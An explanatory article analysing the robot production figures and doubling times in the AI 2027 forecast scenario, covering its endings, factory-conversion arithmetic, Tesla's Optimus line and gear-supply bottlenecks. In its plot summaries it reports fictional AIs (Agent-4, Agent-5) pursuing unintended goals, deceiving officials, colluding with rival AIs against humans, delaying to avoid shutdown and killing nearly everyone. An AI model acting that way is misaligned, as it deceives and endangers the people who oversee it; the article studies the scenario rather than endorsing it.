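# Robot production figures and doubling times in the AI 2027 scenario

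## The AI 2027 scenario and how to read its numbers

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast about artificial intelligence in the form of a story. It narrates the years from mid-2025 to 2030 in the present tense and gives figures for computing power, company revenue, research speed and, from 2028 on, robots. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research organisation, published it online on 3 April 2025.

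Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, previously worked on scenario planning at OpenAI and wrote a similar, shorter scenario in 2021. He wrote the content with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialised in chip production. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote their drafts in a livelier style, according to the project's *About Us* page.

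The team worked forward in time. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote that, and carried on until they reached an ending; then they scrapped the draft and started again. Lifland began the first version in early 2024, so the process took over a year. According to the foreword on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* site, the writers also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments through the same events, and on comments from over 100 readers. (The project's own counts of the exercises vary from "more than a dozen" to over 30, probably because it kept running them.)

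### The plot, as far as the robots need it

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the American AI industry and uses its AI systems to do AI research. In March 2027 it has a "superhuman coder", which matches the best human programmers on AI research tasks, works faster, and is cheap enough to run in many copies. By August its AI can do the whole research job. Each generation of AI speeds up work on the next one. China has stolen one of OpenBrain's models and stays a few months behind, so neither government feels able to stop.

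In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, has goals its makers never intended and is working against them. A joint committee of company and government officials must decide in October whether to keep using it. The AI Futures Project wrote two endings from this point. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December 2027. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends a few months rebuilding its AI on a design that humans can inspect more easily, and reaches superintelligence in April 2028.

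In both endings, the United States and China then set up special economic zones, where the usual red tape no longer applies and AI plans and builds the factories. In 2028 those factories begin producing robots that help build more factories. Lifland calls this the "industrial explosion", following the "intelligence explosion" of 2027. The robot figures therefore assume that superintelligent or nearly superintelligent AI already exists and is running the construction.

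### What kind of claim a number is

The AI 2027 authors were less confident in the scenario's dates than several newspapers assumed. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do all human cognitive work). Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, were later. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, Lifland lists the April 2025 medians as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for himself.

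A forecast's mode and median can differ this much when it has a long tail of late dates. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spread the remaining 45% thinly over the following decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, because the cumulative probability first passes 50% in that year. This forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that 2027 will end without AGI.

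Why keep the earlier date? Partly convenience. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the project, and that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the result as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which leaves about a one-in-five chance of things going at least that quickly. That is probably the most useful single label for the dates. (In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) the team judged that reality was moving about 70–90% as fast as they had predicted.)

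Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the team tried to get the most important points right, such as the timeline and the degree of government involvement, and then filled in smaller details that they knew were individually unlikely. Lifland gave the example of the misaligned AI's exact goals, where the team's best guess had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being correct.

The team aimed for a plausible amount of upheaval overall instead of choosing the most likely event at every step, which would have made the story too calm. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, a writer who always picks the most likely course will never include it, yet the chance of it happening at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52%. Lifland thinks the team may still have included too little upheaval.

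The later chapters of *AI 2027* are less certain than the earlier ones, and the text warns of this twice. The first warning comes at the end of 2026. Up to that point, the scenario mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. After it, AI begins to speed up its own development, and *AI 2027* says the following year's progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than depicted. At five times slower, the events of 2027 would last until the end of 2031. The second warning comes at the October 2027 split. From there on, its authors are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than themselves, which *AI 2027* compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The *About Us* page describes April 2027 as the last point that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction, and every robot figure falls at least nine months after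 that.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) did publish a range for the arrival of superintelligence, in *Takeoff Forecast*. They take the superhuman coder of March 2027 as given, assume no growth in the computing power used for training, and estimate how long the remaining steps would take. Their median date for superintelligence is April 2028, four months later than in the race ending, and their 80% interval runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. An 80% interval normally leaves 10% on either side, so they allowed at least a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence would not arrive this century, even if the superhuman coder arrived on schedule.

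The robot dates carry all the uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive. If it comes five years late, each robot date slips by about five years. The doubling times don't depend on the arrival date in the same way, because how fast robot factories could multiply under superintelligent management depends on engineering and economics. A late start might even help, since the robot industry would be larger to begin with. A reader could therefore think the scenario's dates are far too early but its doubling times are about right, or the reverse.

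### Rates, stocks and doubling times

A production rate is the number of robots that factories make in a month or a year. The stock is the number that exist at a given moment. A production rate of a million robots a month is very different from a stock of a million robots, because a country that kept up that rate for a year would make twelve million.

The doubling time is how long a quantity that grows exponentially takes to double. If N0 is the quantity at the start, T the doubling time and t the time elapsed, then

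N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

Say a factory makes 1,000 robots a month and its output doubles every 12 months. After 24 months it makes 1,000 × 2^(24/12) = 4,000 a month. After 6 months it makes 1,000 × 2^(6/12), or about 1,414, compared with 1,500 if growth were linear. The same formula can be used to find the doubling time from two output figures. If output goes from 1,000 to 10,000 a month in a year, it has doubled about 3.32 times (2^3.32 is roughly 10), so the doubling time was 12/3.32, or about 3.6 months.

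That tenfold rise is one order of magnitude. Kokotajlo and colleagues also use the term for the speed of growth, which can be confusing. In that sense, each order of magnitude divides the economy's doubling time by ten rather than multiplying its size by ten. They take the present world economy to double about every twenty years, or grow by 3.5% a year. Growth one order of magnitude faster means a doubling every two years, and two orders of magnitude faster means a doubling every 0.2 years, or about ten weeks.

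A doubling time also depends on which quantity is being measured. Robot output, the stock of robots, and the robot economy (the authors' term for the robots together with the factories, mines and power plants that AI runs) can each grow at a different rate. Output and stock share a doubling time only after a long period of steady exponential growth. The table uses the factory from the example and assumes that no robots exist at the start and that none wear out.

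| Years since start | Output per month | Stock of robots | Growth of stock over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 2,000 | 17,300 | – |
| 2 | 4,000 | 51,900 | 3.0 times |
| 3 | 8,000 | 121,200 | 2.3 times |
| 4 | 16,000 | 259,700 | 2.1 times |

Output doubles every year from the beginning. The stock triples in the second year and only gradually settles towards doubling. The reason is visible in the formula for the stock, which comes from adding up all the output so far:

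S(t) = S0 + (r0 × T / ln 2) × (2^(t/T) − 1)

Here S0 is the stock at the start, r0 is the initial production rate, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The stock follows the same exponential curve as output only if S0 equals r0 × T / ln 2, which in this example is 17.3 months of output at the initial rate. A process that has been growing steadily for years will have built up about that much stock, but a new industry will not have.

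Robot output and the stock of robots can have very different doubling times. A factory that makes 1,000 robots every month never doubles its output, but its stock doubles from 12,000 to 24,000 between the end of the first year and the end of the second, then takes two more years to double again. Doubling times can also mislead when a company buys existing plants and refits them. Its output may jump tenfold in a few months, but a doubling time calculated from that jump measures how quickly existing buildings can be converted. It is a poor guide to how fast a robot economy grows once it has to construct its own. The distinction matters because AI 2027 gives robot output per month but applies its doubling time of about a year to the economy of the zones as a whole.

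### Where the robot reasoning sits

AI 2027 argues for its robot figures briefly, in an expandable box on the website headed "Robot economy doubling times". The PDF prints the argument twice, in nearly the same words, as Appendix Q for the race ending and Appendix U for the slowdown. The box recounts how countries converted their factories in the Second World War, describes a similar conversion under superintelligent management, and lists reference points for how fast things reproduce, from national economies to car factories to insects. Most of the estimating is in footnotes to the box and to the February 2028 chapter of the slowdown ending. AI 2027 introduces one of these as "quick napkin math", and another, on the speed of factory conversion, ends with the authors' remark that they are of course very uncertain. AI 2027 gives no probabilities or ranges for any of these estimates.

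Other parts of the scenario have much more supporting research. The AI Futures Project's *Research*, the site's page of supporting papers, lists five supplements, on compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security, but none on robots. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) is about when the superhuman coder will arrive. The takeoff supplement covers improvements in AI software rather than an industrial explosion. It includes a simulation with published code and an interval around each estimate, both of which the robot box lacks.

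In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander credited these papers with turning the scenario "from cool story to research-backed debate contribution". That may be slightly generous, since Lifland says only some of them fed directly into the plot. Dean's compute figures and the work on AI goals did, but the timelines and takeoff models came late and mostly explained choices the team had already made. Still, a reader who doubts the scenario's date for the superhuman coder can dispute the parameters behind it, which are set out in a long document.

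AI 2027 covers robots in a box and its footnotes. It "basically agree[s] with" the "Industrial Explosion" section of a report by the research group Forethought, which is a few pages long, and offers its own version as an alternative to reading that section.

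## When mass production begins and what each ending states

The main production figure in AI 2027 is a million robots a month. Factories reach it by the end of 2028 in the race ending and are due to reach it about six months earlier in the slowdown ending. The only other monthly figure is an estimate of 100,000 for a first batch of refitted car plants. Otherwise, AI 2027 describes the growth in words such as "commonplace" and "overcrowded".

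The table lists the dated statements about robots in the two endings, along with the arrival of superintelligence for reference.

| Date | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | – | Several companies, such as Tesla, have made large fleets of robots |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence arrives | – |
| February 2028 | – | US and China announce special economic zones; OpenBrain starts converting car plants; projection of a million units a month by mid-year |
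| April 2028 | – | Superintelligence arrives |
| May 2028 | – | Zones are up and running; new robots match or exceed human dexterity in most movements |
| June 2028 | – | Factories around the world run day and night with newly recruited human workers |
| 2028, no month given | US and China create special economic zones | – |
| October 2028 | – | Exponential growth in robots and factories has continued |
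| End of 2028 | A million new robots a month; zone economy doubles in less than a year | – |
| 2029 | Both countries have swarms of insect-sized and bird-sized drones | Robots are commonplace |
| Late 2029 | Zones are overcrowded; new ones open around the world | – |
| Early 2030 | Robot economy fills the old zones, the new zones and large parts of the ocean | – |
| Around 2030 | Factories and solar panels spread over prairies and icecaps | Drones assist a bloodless coup in China; rockets begin settling the solar system |
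| By 2035 | Robots have put trillions of tons of planetary material into orbit around the sun | – |

AI 2027 gives no robot production figures before the story splits into two endings in October 2027. The key metrics for 2026 on the AI Futures Project's website include AI spending, electricity use and OpenBrain's revenue, but not robots. The shared part of the story includes a "Centralized Development Zone" in China, which is easy to confuse with the later special economic zones. It is a secure site for datacentres at a nuclear power plant and does not involve robots.

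### The race ending

In the race ending, the robot build-up begins as an arms programme. By 2028 Agent-5, the superintelligence that secretly serves Agent-4, advises most senior American officials. It convinces the US military that China is using AI to develop drones, robots and hypersonic missiles, and promises weapons that can counter them. Chinese AIs make the same argument about America in Beijing. Neither military is getting honest advice, because the leading AIs on the two sides have already agreed to support each other against the humans.

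Both governments then create networks of special economic zones. AI 2027 gives no month for this, but the chapter opens in mid-2028 and covers the preceding half-year as well as what follows, so the zones probably date from around the middle of the year. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. Some of the new manufacturing capacity goes to consumer goods and some to weapons, but most goes to building more capacity. AI 2027 says that "they" are producing a million new robots a month by the end of the year.

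The doubling time comes in the next sentence. If the zones were truly autonomous, their economy would double in about a year; because they can trade with the human economy, it doubles faster. The authors don't estimate how much faster. "About a year" therefore describes a closed economy that doesn't exist in the story at this point, and it sets an upper limit on the doubling time of the one that does. (The one-year figure leans on how quickly a car factory makes its own weight in cars.)

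From 2029 on, the race ending describes the robot economy's growth by the space it fills. By late 2029 the zones have no room left, and early investors, now trillionaires, make it easy to open more around the world. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the new zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months it expands around the areas where humans live, until the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030.

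None of these passages gives the number of robots built per month or the area of a zone, so readers can't calculate a production rate from the word "overcrowded" and would have to extrapolate to get a figure for 2029. If output doubled in a year, it would reach two million robots a month by the end of 2029, but AI 2027 never gives that number, and it is doubtful that growth at that rate could fill the zones and part of the ocean so soon.

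### The slowdown ending

The slowdown ending is more specific about how production starts. In February 2028, OpenBrain has an AI called Safer-3, which is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Safer-3 sets out three strategies for the President: hold back and let China overtake, race hard, or make a deal. The President chooses to race. Both countries announce special economic zones, and OpenBrain begins buying and converting car factories.

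In AI 2027, designing the robots is easy, but production is slowed by physical work, because people have to buy and assemble equipment, and then make and move the machines. In a footnote, AI 2027 adds that AI designers have excellent simulations but still need some real-world experiments, though many fewer than human roboticists would. It also assumes that by 2027 several technology companies have already produced large fleets of robots and have factories for making them, which gives the AI far more data to learn from. This is the only claim about robots in either ending that readers can check before 2028 begins, and it is rather vague because AI 2027 doesn't put a number on "large".

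AI 2027 estimates that a tenth of America's car factories, once converted, might make 100,000 robots a month. Within the story, production of the various new robots is then "projected to reach a million units a month by mid-year". The scenario doesn't say who made the projection.

The projection of a million robots a month by mid-2028 probably comes true in this ending, but no later passage confirms it. In May the zones are running, though there are too few robots to take everybody's job and the Pentagon gets first priority. The economic and military build-up continues in June, and a treaty with China slows the arms build-up over the summer. The treaty evidently does not stop the factories, because by October the "exponential growth in robots, factories, and radical new technologies has continued". That passage is the closest to confirmation, but it gives no output figure. AI 2027 defends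 the projection as plausible in a footnote, which suggests that it is meant to hold. Without confirmation, it is safer to write that factories "were due to make a million robots a month by mid-2028" than that they did.

The slowdown ending gives no doubling time for 2028 or 2029 either. The figure of "about a year" comes from the race ending. AI 2027 presumably assumes similar growth in both endings, since both link to the same box about robot economies, but it never applies the figure to the slowdown. The slowdown's 2029 is also much less crowded. Robots become commonplace alongside fusion power and flying cars, and nothing suggests that the zones have run out of room.

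The AI Futures Project's website and the PDF agree on every robot date and production figure. But in the slowdown ending, the website puts the AI workforce in April 2028 at almost half a million superhuman AI researchers, while the PDF puts it at almost a million. This discrepancy matters for the robots because AI 2027 justifies its fast factory conversion by the number of superintelligences managing it, which a footnote puts at almost a million.

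That footnote has a second problem. Conversion starts in February, but superintelligence doesn't arrive in this branch until April. The February workforce is 400,000 copies of Safer-3, each thinking at 75 times human speed. That is equivalent to 30 million experts working at normal speed, so a shortage of management is unlikely under any of these counts. But Safer-3 doesn't meet the scenario's own definition of superintelligence, and it would be in charge for roughly the first half of the period before the million-a-month target.

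### What counts as a robot

The million covers "all the new kinds of robot", according to a footnote in the slowdown ending. These include general-purpose humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment. Most of the new robots work in factories and on construction sites. Many others are weapons, and AI 2027 counts missiles as well as drones among them.

Another footnote broadens the term "robot" further. AI 2027 acknowledges that many of the factory robots don't move around and would be better described as new machine tools or laboratory equipment. Its examples include a metal 3D printer far more precise than today's and a chemical process that extracts useful materials from ore more cheaply. Such a process is hard to count in units.

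A humanoid, a missile, a driverless lorry and a 3D printer would each add one to the total. AI 2027 doesn't break the total down by type, though the mix greatly affects how hard the target is to reach. AI 2027 puts American car production at about a million a month. Making a million robots a month would therefore require an industry the size of the whole American car industry if the average robot were as big and complicated as a car, but a far smaller one if most were small drones.

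Whether a million robots a month would exceed present-day production depends on the definition of a robot. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts annual output at about 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. A million a month is 12 million a year, which is about 21 times the output of robotic arms, but only three-quarters of the output of drones and roughly a third of that of wheeled robots. By the broadest definition, the world already makes several million robots a month.

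The scenario's robots are much more capable than these. By May 2028 they can pass the "Coffee Test", proposed by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. When a robot is online, a large AI in a datacentre controls it remotely, which makes it smarter than a human. Without a connection, it relies on a smaller AI in its body that can handle most simple jobs. Keeping the large AI in a datacentre should make the robots cheaper to build, but they need a reliable network to work at their best.

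The race ending gives no definition of its own and refers only to "new robots", which presumably means the same mixture.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a LessWrong forum discussion, includes the objection that the scenario puts too much emphasis on humanoid robots, given that billions of human bodies already exist. The objection has some force against the coffee-making robots of May 2028 but little against the production figure, because humanoids are only one of the three examples and could be a small share of the million. The scenario also relies heavily on existing human bodies in its early stages.

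### Who builds the factories at first

In both endings, humans do the first round of building and fitting under AI direction. In the race ending, people who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high salaries and equity. Agent-5 instructs them in minute detail through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, because its factory designs are generations ahead of anything they know.

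The slowdown ending has a similar arrangement. AIs watch each factory worker through cameras and explain how to install each piece of equipment. Other copies phone every current and potential supplier to track parts. In June 2028, when production is due to reach a million robots a month, factories around the world still rely on shifts of newly recruited people.

The first million robots a month would therefore depend heavily on human labour and on factories that humans had already built. The plan in AI 2027 is for those robots to help build newer factories, which make better robots, which build better factories again, until the robot economy is as large as the human one. Only then does it have to supply all its own raw materials and energy. Output in mid-2028 would be much better evidence of how fast people can refit existing plants under expert instruction than of how fast robots can reproduce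 an industrial economy by themselves.

AI 2027 gives no date for robots taking over most of the construction work. In the race ending, this must happen before late 2029, when humans realise they are obsolete and only a few niche trades still deal with the robot economy, such as collecting disused equipment for scrap. In the slowdown ending, people in 2029 expect AIs and robots to do almost everything "in a few years", so the handover seems to take longer. Astral Codex Ten's introduction to the scenario dates the automation of most of the economy to around 2029, but Alexander added that he and some others on the team expected automation to go more slowly than in the story.

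### Why the slowdown ending has robots sooner

The slowdown ending reaches superintelligence four months later than the race ending, but it is projected to produce a million robots a month about six months earlier.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Special economic zones | 2028, probably around mid-year | February 2028 |
| A million robots a month | By the end of 2028 | Mid-2028 (projected) |
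| Time from superintelligence to a million a month | About 12 months | About 2 months |
| Time from zones to a million a month | Perhaps 6 months | 4 to 5 months |

The endings differ mainly in when the build-up begins. In the slowdown branch, governments announce zones two months before superintelligence arrives, while in the race branch they seem to wait until about half a year after it. This explains most of why the slowdown branch looks about six times as fast when measured from superintelligence. Measured from the zones, factories take perhaps six months in one branch and four or five in the other, which is close given how loosely AI 2027 dates the race ending.

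Agent-5's priorities may partly explain the wait. At the end of 2027, it cares more about reliability than speed. Humans could still shut it down, and a delay of a few years would matter very little to it in the long run, so it prefers to build influence through the existing political system. An AI with those priorities might well put off a conspicuous construction programme, though AI 2027 never makes this connection.

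The difference could also be an accident of drafting. The AI Futures Project finished the race ending first and then took the slowdown ending through several versions, and the team may never have compared the two robot schedules. Two similar passages suggest this. Both endings describe people losing their jobs, "stratospheric" GDP growth and rapidly rising tax revenue in almost identical words, but the race ending places this in mid-2028 and the slowdown ending in October. The race ending is therefore a few months ahead on the wider economy but about six months behind on robots. These may both be possible, but AI 2027 doesn't explain how.

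Readers shouldn't treat the two dates as a considered range for how long mass production takes after superintelligence. AI 2027 doesn't present them as one, and the slowdown ending's figure depends on a programme that was already under way when superintelligence arrived.

The comparison also depends on whose robots the race ending's figure includes. The paragraph with the figure begins with America and China both creating zones and ends with "they" producing a million robots a month. "They" could mean the two countries or all the zones together, but the sentences in between are about Wall Street and Agent-5, which makes an American total possible. The AI Futures Project's web version has the same ambiguous wording. If the figure is a joint total and the two countries produce equal amounts, each makes only 500,000 a month.

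The slowdown figure seems more likely to cover only American production, because it follows directly from American car production and OpenBrain's purchase of the factories. China also has zones in that ending, but AI 2027 doesn't estimate their output separately. If China matched the projected American output, the two countries together would be making two million robots a month by mid-2028. If the race figure covers both countries, that is twice their combined monthly output at the end of 2028 in the race ending.

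## Converting car factories to reach a million robots a month

AI 2027 gives a very short calculation before it projects a million robots a month. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so a tenth of its car factories, once converted, might make 100,000 robots a month.

The car figure is slightly high but good enough. American plants assembled 10.52 million vehicles in 2024, the last full year before the scenario came out, or 877,000 a month, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2025). *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026) gives 10.16 million for 2025, or 847,000 a month, and a rate equivalent to 913,000 a month for June 2026. The car figure holds only if "cars" includes trucks. Only 1.28 million of the vehicles assembled in 2025 were officially classified as "autos", and most of the others were light trucks,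 a class that includes pickups and most SUVs. Using the official totals, a tenth of the industry would make about 85,000 to 90,000 robots a month at one robot per vehicle.

### Buying the plants

OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by this point in the story. A footnote in AI 2027 gives three reasons it can get the factories: a fraction of a percent of its equity would pay for them, their owners expect huge profits and are eager to become partners, and the government supports the plan.

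The spending is plausible given OpenBrain's valuation, since half a percent of $10 trillion is $50 billion. Epoch AI estimates that car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot of floor a year, so a tenth of the American industry would occupy roughly 10 million square feet, or three or four plants the size of Ford's in Louisville, Kentucky. OpenBrain could offer more than $12 billion for each, well above what a car plant normally costs to build.

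Owners would plausibly be willing to sell, too, at least for the first tenth. In 2026, Tesla gave up its Model S and Model X line in Fremont, California, to make room for its Optimus humanoid. According to Digital Today (2026), the line could build 100,000 cars a year, but the two models had recently sold about 30,000 a year. Other carmakers presumably have underused lines that they would be glad to sell to a $10 trillion company. They would be much more reluctant to sell their best lines, and a government that wanted robots might still worry about next year's supply of cars.

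### The missing factor of ten

AI 2027 does not calculate how production would rise from 100,000 robots a month to a million. It defends only the speed of the conversion, but converting factories faster would let them reach the same monthly output sooner without increasing it. To make ten times as many robots, OpenBrain needs more factories, more robots from each factory, or smaller and simpler robots.

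If converted factories made one robot for each car they used to make, producing a million robots a month would take slightly more than the whole American car industry, based on the Federal Reserve's figures. Americans would have to import their new cars or go without. The scenario's calculation covers only American plants, but plants abroad could help. The world makes around 90 million vehicles a year, or 7.5 million a month, so a million robots a month would replace about 13% of world output.

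Weight gives a far more generous answer. A car weighs about two tonnes, the figure the scenario's authors use for Teslas elsewhere, and a humanoid might weigh 100 kg. A plant that processes the same mass of material could therefore make 20 robots for each car it used to make. A tenth of the American industry would produce

100,000 cars × 2,000 kg ÷ 100 kg = 2,000,000 robots a month

and OpenBrain could reach its target with only a twentieth of the industry.

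Benjamin Todd's January 2025 post *How quickly could robots scale up?* applied the same reasoning to the whole world. Todd multiplied 90 million cars a year by 1,500 kg each to get 135 billion kg, then divided by 80 kg per robot to get about 1.7 billion robots. He assumed that factories would be half as efficient at making robots, and rounded the result to a billion a year, "perhaps in under 5 years". The estimate assumes robots that can do human physical work. Todd expected such robots to eventually cost less than a dollar an hour to run, so demand would be enormous, which also supports the scenario's claim about eager factory owners.

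Todd's assumptions imply 9.4 robots per car. At that rate, OpenBrain's plants, which used to make 100,000 cars a month, would make 940,000 robots a month, close to the scenario's projection of a million. The scenario's figure may well come from similar reasoning, but this is a guess, because the February 2028 chapter doesn't give a weight for the robots or a conversion efficiency.

Todd asked readers who knew about manufacturing to check the estimate, and several found problems. One said that a humanoid has more motors and joints per kilogram than a car, so each kilogram needs more machine time. Todd agreed that allowing another factor of two for this was reasonable, which would reduce the output from OpenBrain's tenth of the industry to about 470,000 robots a month. Another reader pointed out that people would still want cars and would pay more for them as production fell. This matters much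 more for Todd's estimate than for a plan that uses a tenth of one country's plants, though even half the world's plants would still make half a billion robots a year.

Todd had seen a suggestion that batteries for a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's present lithium production. At that ratio, a million robots a month would need about 12% of present production, which would be hard to find within a few months but not impossible. Epoch AI doesn't consider batteries a binding constraint, because the world already makes about 2 billion kWh of them a year. Even at 5 kWh per robot, a year's output of 12 million robots would use 3% of that.

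The most serious objection was that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. A reader argued that car plants depend on whole regions of suppliers, and on suppliers to those suppliers, and that robots need fine mechanical parts that no one yet makes in volume. Each finished robot would also need testing and calibration. The reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. The point about suppliers has held up better than that estimate, which now looks much too long because Tesla was building several hundred humanoids a week by August 2026.

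### Floor space and staff

Epoch AI used floor area to estimate how many humanoids a factory can make. Its main evidence is RoboFab, the humanoid maker Agility's 70,000-square-foot factory, which has a target of 10,000 robots a year. Epoch AI assumed that RoboFab would make 60% of that, or 6,000, which is about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year. Car factories make 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, so making a humanoid takes about as much floor area as making a car.

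On this estimate, the scenario's first step is about right, but its second needs more floor space than the whole American car industry has. A tenth of the industry would make around 90,000 humanoids a month if the industry makes a million cars a month, or 76,000 on the official 2025 total. Making a million humanoids a month would need 133 million square feet, or about 24 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. The whole industry has about 100 million square feet at Epoch AI's density.

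However, Epoch AI's density is based on a discounted production target that RoboFab is far from meeting. The factory currently makes perhaps 150 to 500 robots a year, 12 to 40 times fewer than the estimate assumes. But a small early factory is weak evidence of how many robots a large automated line could make in the same floor space.

Staffing seems less of a problem. For 10 million humanoids a year, a little below the scenario's rate, Epoch AI estimates 110 million square feet of factory, 40,000 construction workers and between 40,000 and 120,000 people to run the plants. The lower operating figure is based on battery factories and the higher one on car plants. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and if every factory needed as many workers per square foot, the total would be nearly 800,000, though economies of scale should reduce that considerably. The scenario also has plenty of displaced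 workers for AI to direct, and converted car plants already have workforces.

### Tesla's conversion in Fremont

Tesla's new Optimus line is a real example of the factory conversion OpenBrain carries out in the scenario. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) put the capacity of the Model S and Model X line at 100,000 cars a year. Six months later, Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) announced a replacement designed for a million robots a year. That is ten robots for each car of capacity, exactly the factor missing from the scenario. Twelve such lines would make a million robots a month and displace capacity for 1.2 million cars a year, about 12% of American output.

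The table compares these ratios, using the scenario's round figure of a million cars a month.

| Basis | Robots per car | Robots a month from a tenth of US car plants | Share of US car industry needed for a million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor space (Epoch AI) | 0.9 | 90,000 | 111% |
| The scenario's first step (AI 2027) | 1 | 100,000 | 100% |
| Weight, at half efficiency (Todd) | 9.4 | 940,000 | 11% |
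| Design of the Fremont line (Tesla) | 10 | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| Weight alone (2-tonne car, 100 kg robot) | 20 | 2,000,000 | 5% |

Epoch AI and Tesla differ greatly on how much floor space robot production needs. Tesla is also preparing a second line in Texas, which it plans to expand to 10 million robots a year in the long term. Epoch AI's density implies that this would need 20 factories the size of the one Tesla already has there. If Tesla is even half right, floor space won't stop OpenBrain from making a million robots a month. But nobody has run a humanoid line at anything like these rates, and the Fremont ratio may be too optimistic for other car factories, because a low-volume luxury car line probably had more room per car than an ordinary one.

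Tesla's output is far below the design capacity. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that production rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred a week in August. Managers wanted a line that could make more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year, and eventually about 20,000. Tesla keeps most of the robots for testing, training and data collection. Problems included fragile hands, misaligned parts on the assembly line, and suppliers whose quality slipped at higher volumes.

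The conversion went quickly. Tesla stopped making the two cars in early May 2026. It planned to strip out the whole old line and install new wiring, communications and test equipment, so it was mainly reusing the building and the workforce. On 21 October, Elon Musk told investors that early production had begun and most of the line was in place. That took five and a half months, slightly less than the 6 to 10 months Epoch AI gives for refitting an American car plant. Ford needed 8 to 10 months in Louisville just to switch from petrol cars to electric ones. A new factory in the West usually takes two years or more, which is why OpenBrain would want to buy old ones. China can build a new factory in 6 to 9 months if cost isn't a constraint, so conversion would save it less time.

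Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reported that Musk expected the Fremont line, once started, to need "a year, maybe longer" to reach a million robots a year. The conversion would therefore take at least 17 months from the last car to full output, while OpenBrain has four or five. At the fivefold speed-up assumed in AI 2027, 17 months would shrink to about three and a half, so the schedule works only if superintelligent management is that much faster.

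Superintelligence would probably help with some of Tesla's delays more than others. Part of the wait is for a finished design. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Tesla was still changing the hands in October and that its custom gears had reliability problems. In the scenario, AI designs robots at superhuman speed, so this part of the delay might almost disappear. The supply of parts is harder to speed up. A carmaker can buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing companies, but for Optimus "there is no supply chain", Musk said on Tesla's second-quarter call (transcript from AllMind AI). Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself. Musk expected production to stay low for a long time at first because so many of the parts were new.

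### The gears in the joints

According to Epoch AI, the scarcest parts are precision reducers, compact gearboxes that sit between a motor and a joint. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, or torque, whereas a robot's knee has to turn slowly and lift a heavy leg. A reducer trades speed for torque. With a ratio of 100 to 1, for example, a motor running at 3,000 revolutions a minute turns the joint at 30, with nearly 100 times the torque. The gears have to fit closely, or the robot's hand will wobble and miss what it reaches for.

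A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, depending on the design. Epoch AI's sample robot uses six planetary gearboxes, in joints that carry a lot of weight such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary gearboxes of this quality a year and about 2 million cycloidal reducers. Each supply is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year:

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 2,000,000 ÷ 4 = 500,000

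That is about 42,000 humanoids a month, a theoretical maximum that assumes every such reducer in the world goes to humanoids and none to the machines that use them now. If all its robots were humanoids, OpenBrain would need 2.4 times that supply to make its first 100,000 a month, and 24 times to make a million a month.

Several other parts would run short before humanoid production reached a million a month.

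| Component | Humanoids a month that present world supply allows | Expansion needed for a million a month |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 42,000 | 24 times |
| Strain wave gears (wrists and fingers) | 83,000 | 12 times |
| Torque sensors, high-resolution encoders | 104,000 | 9.6 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 125,000 | 8 times |
| Motion controllers | 313,000 | 3.2 times |
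| Servo motors | 379,000 | 2.6 times |

The lower rows are less certain than the top one because public figures for these parts are scarce. Epoch AI thinks its estimates for them are probably too low. Cameras, bearings and wiring are not an obstacle.

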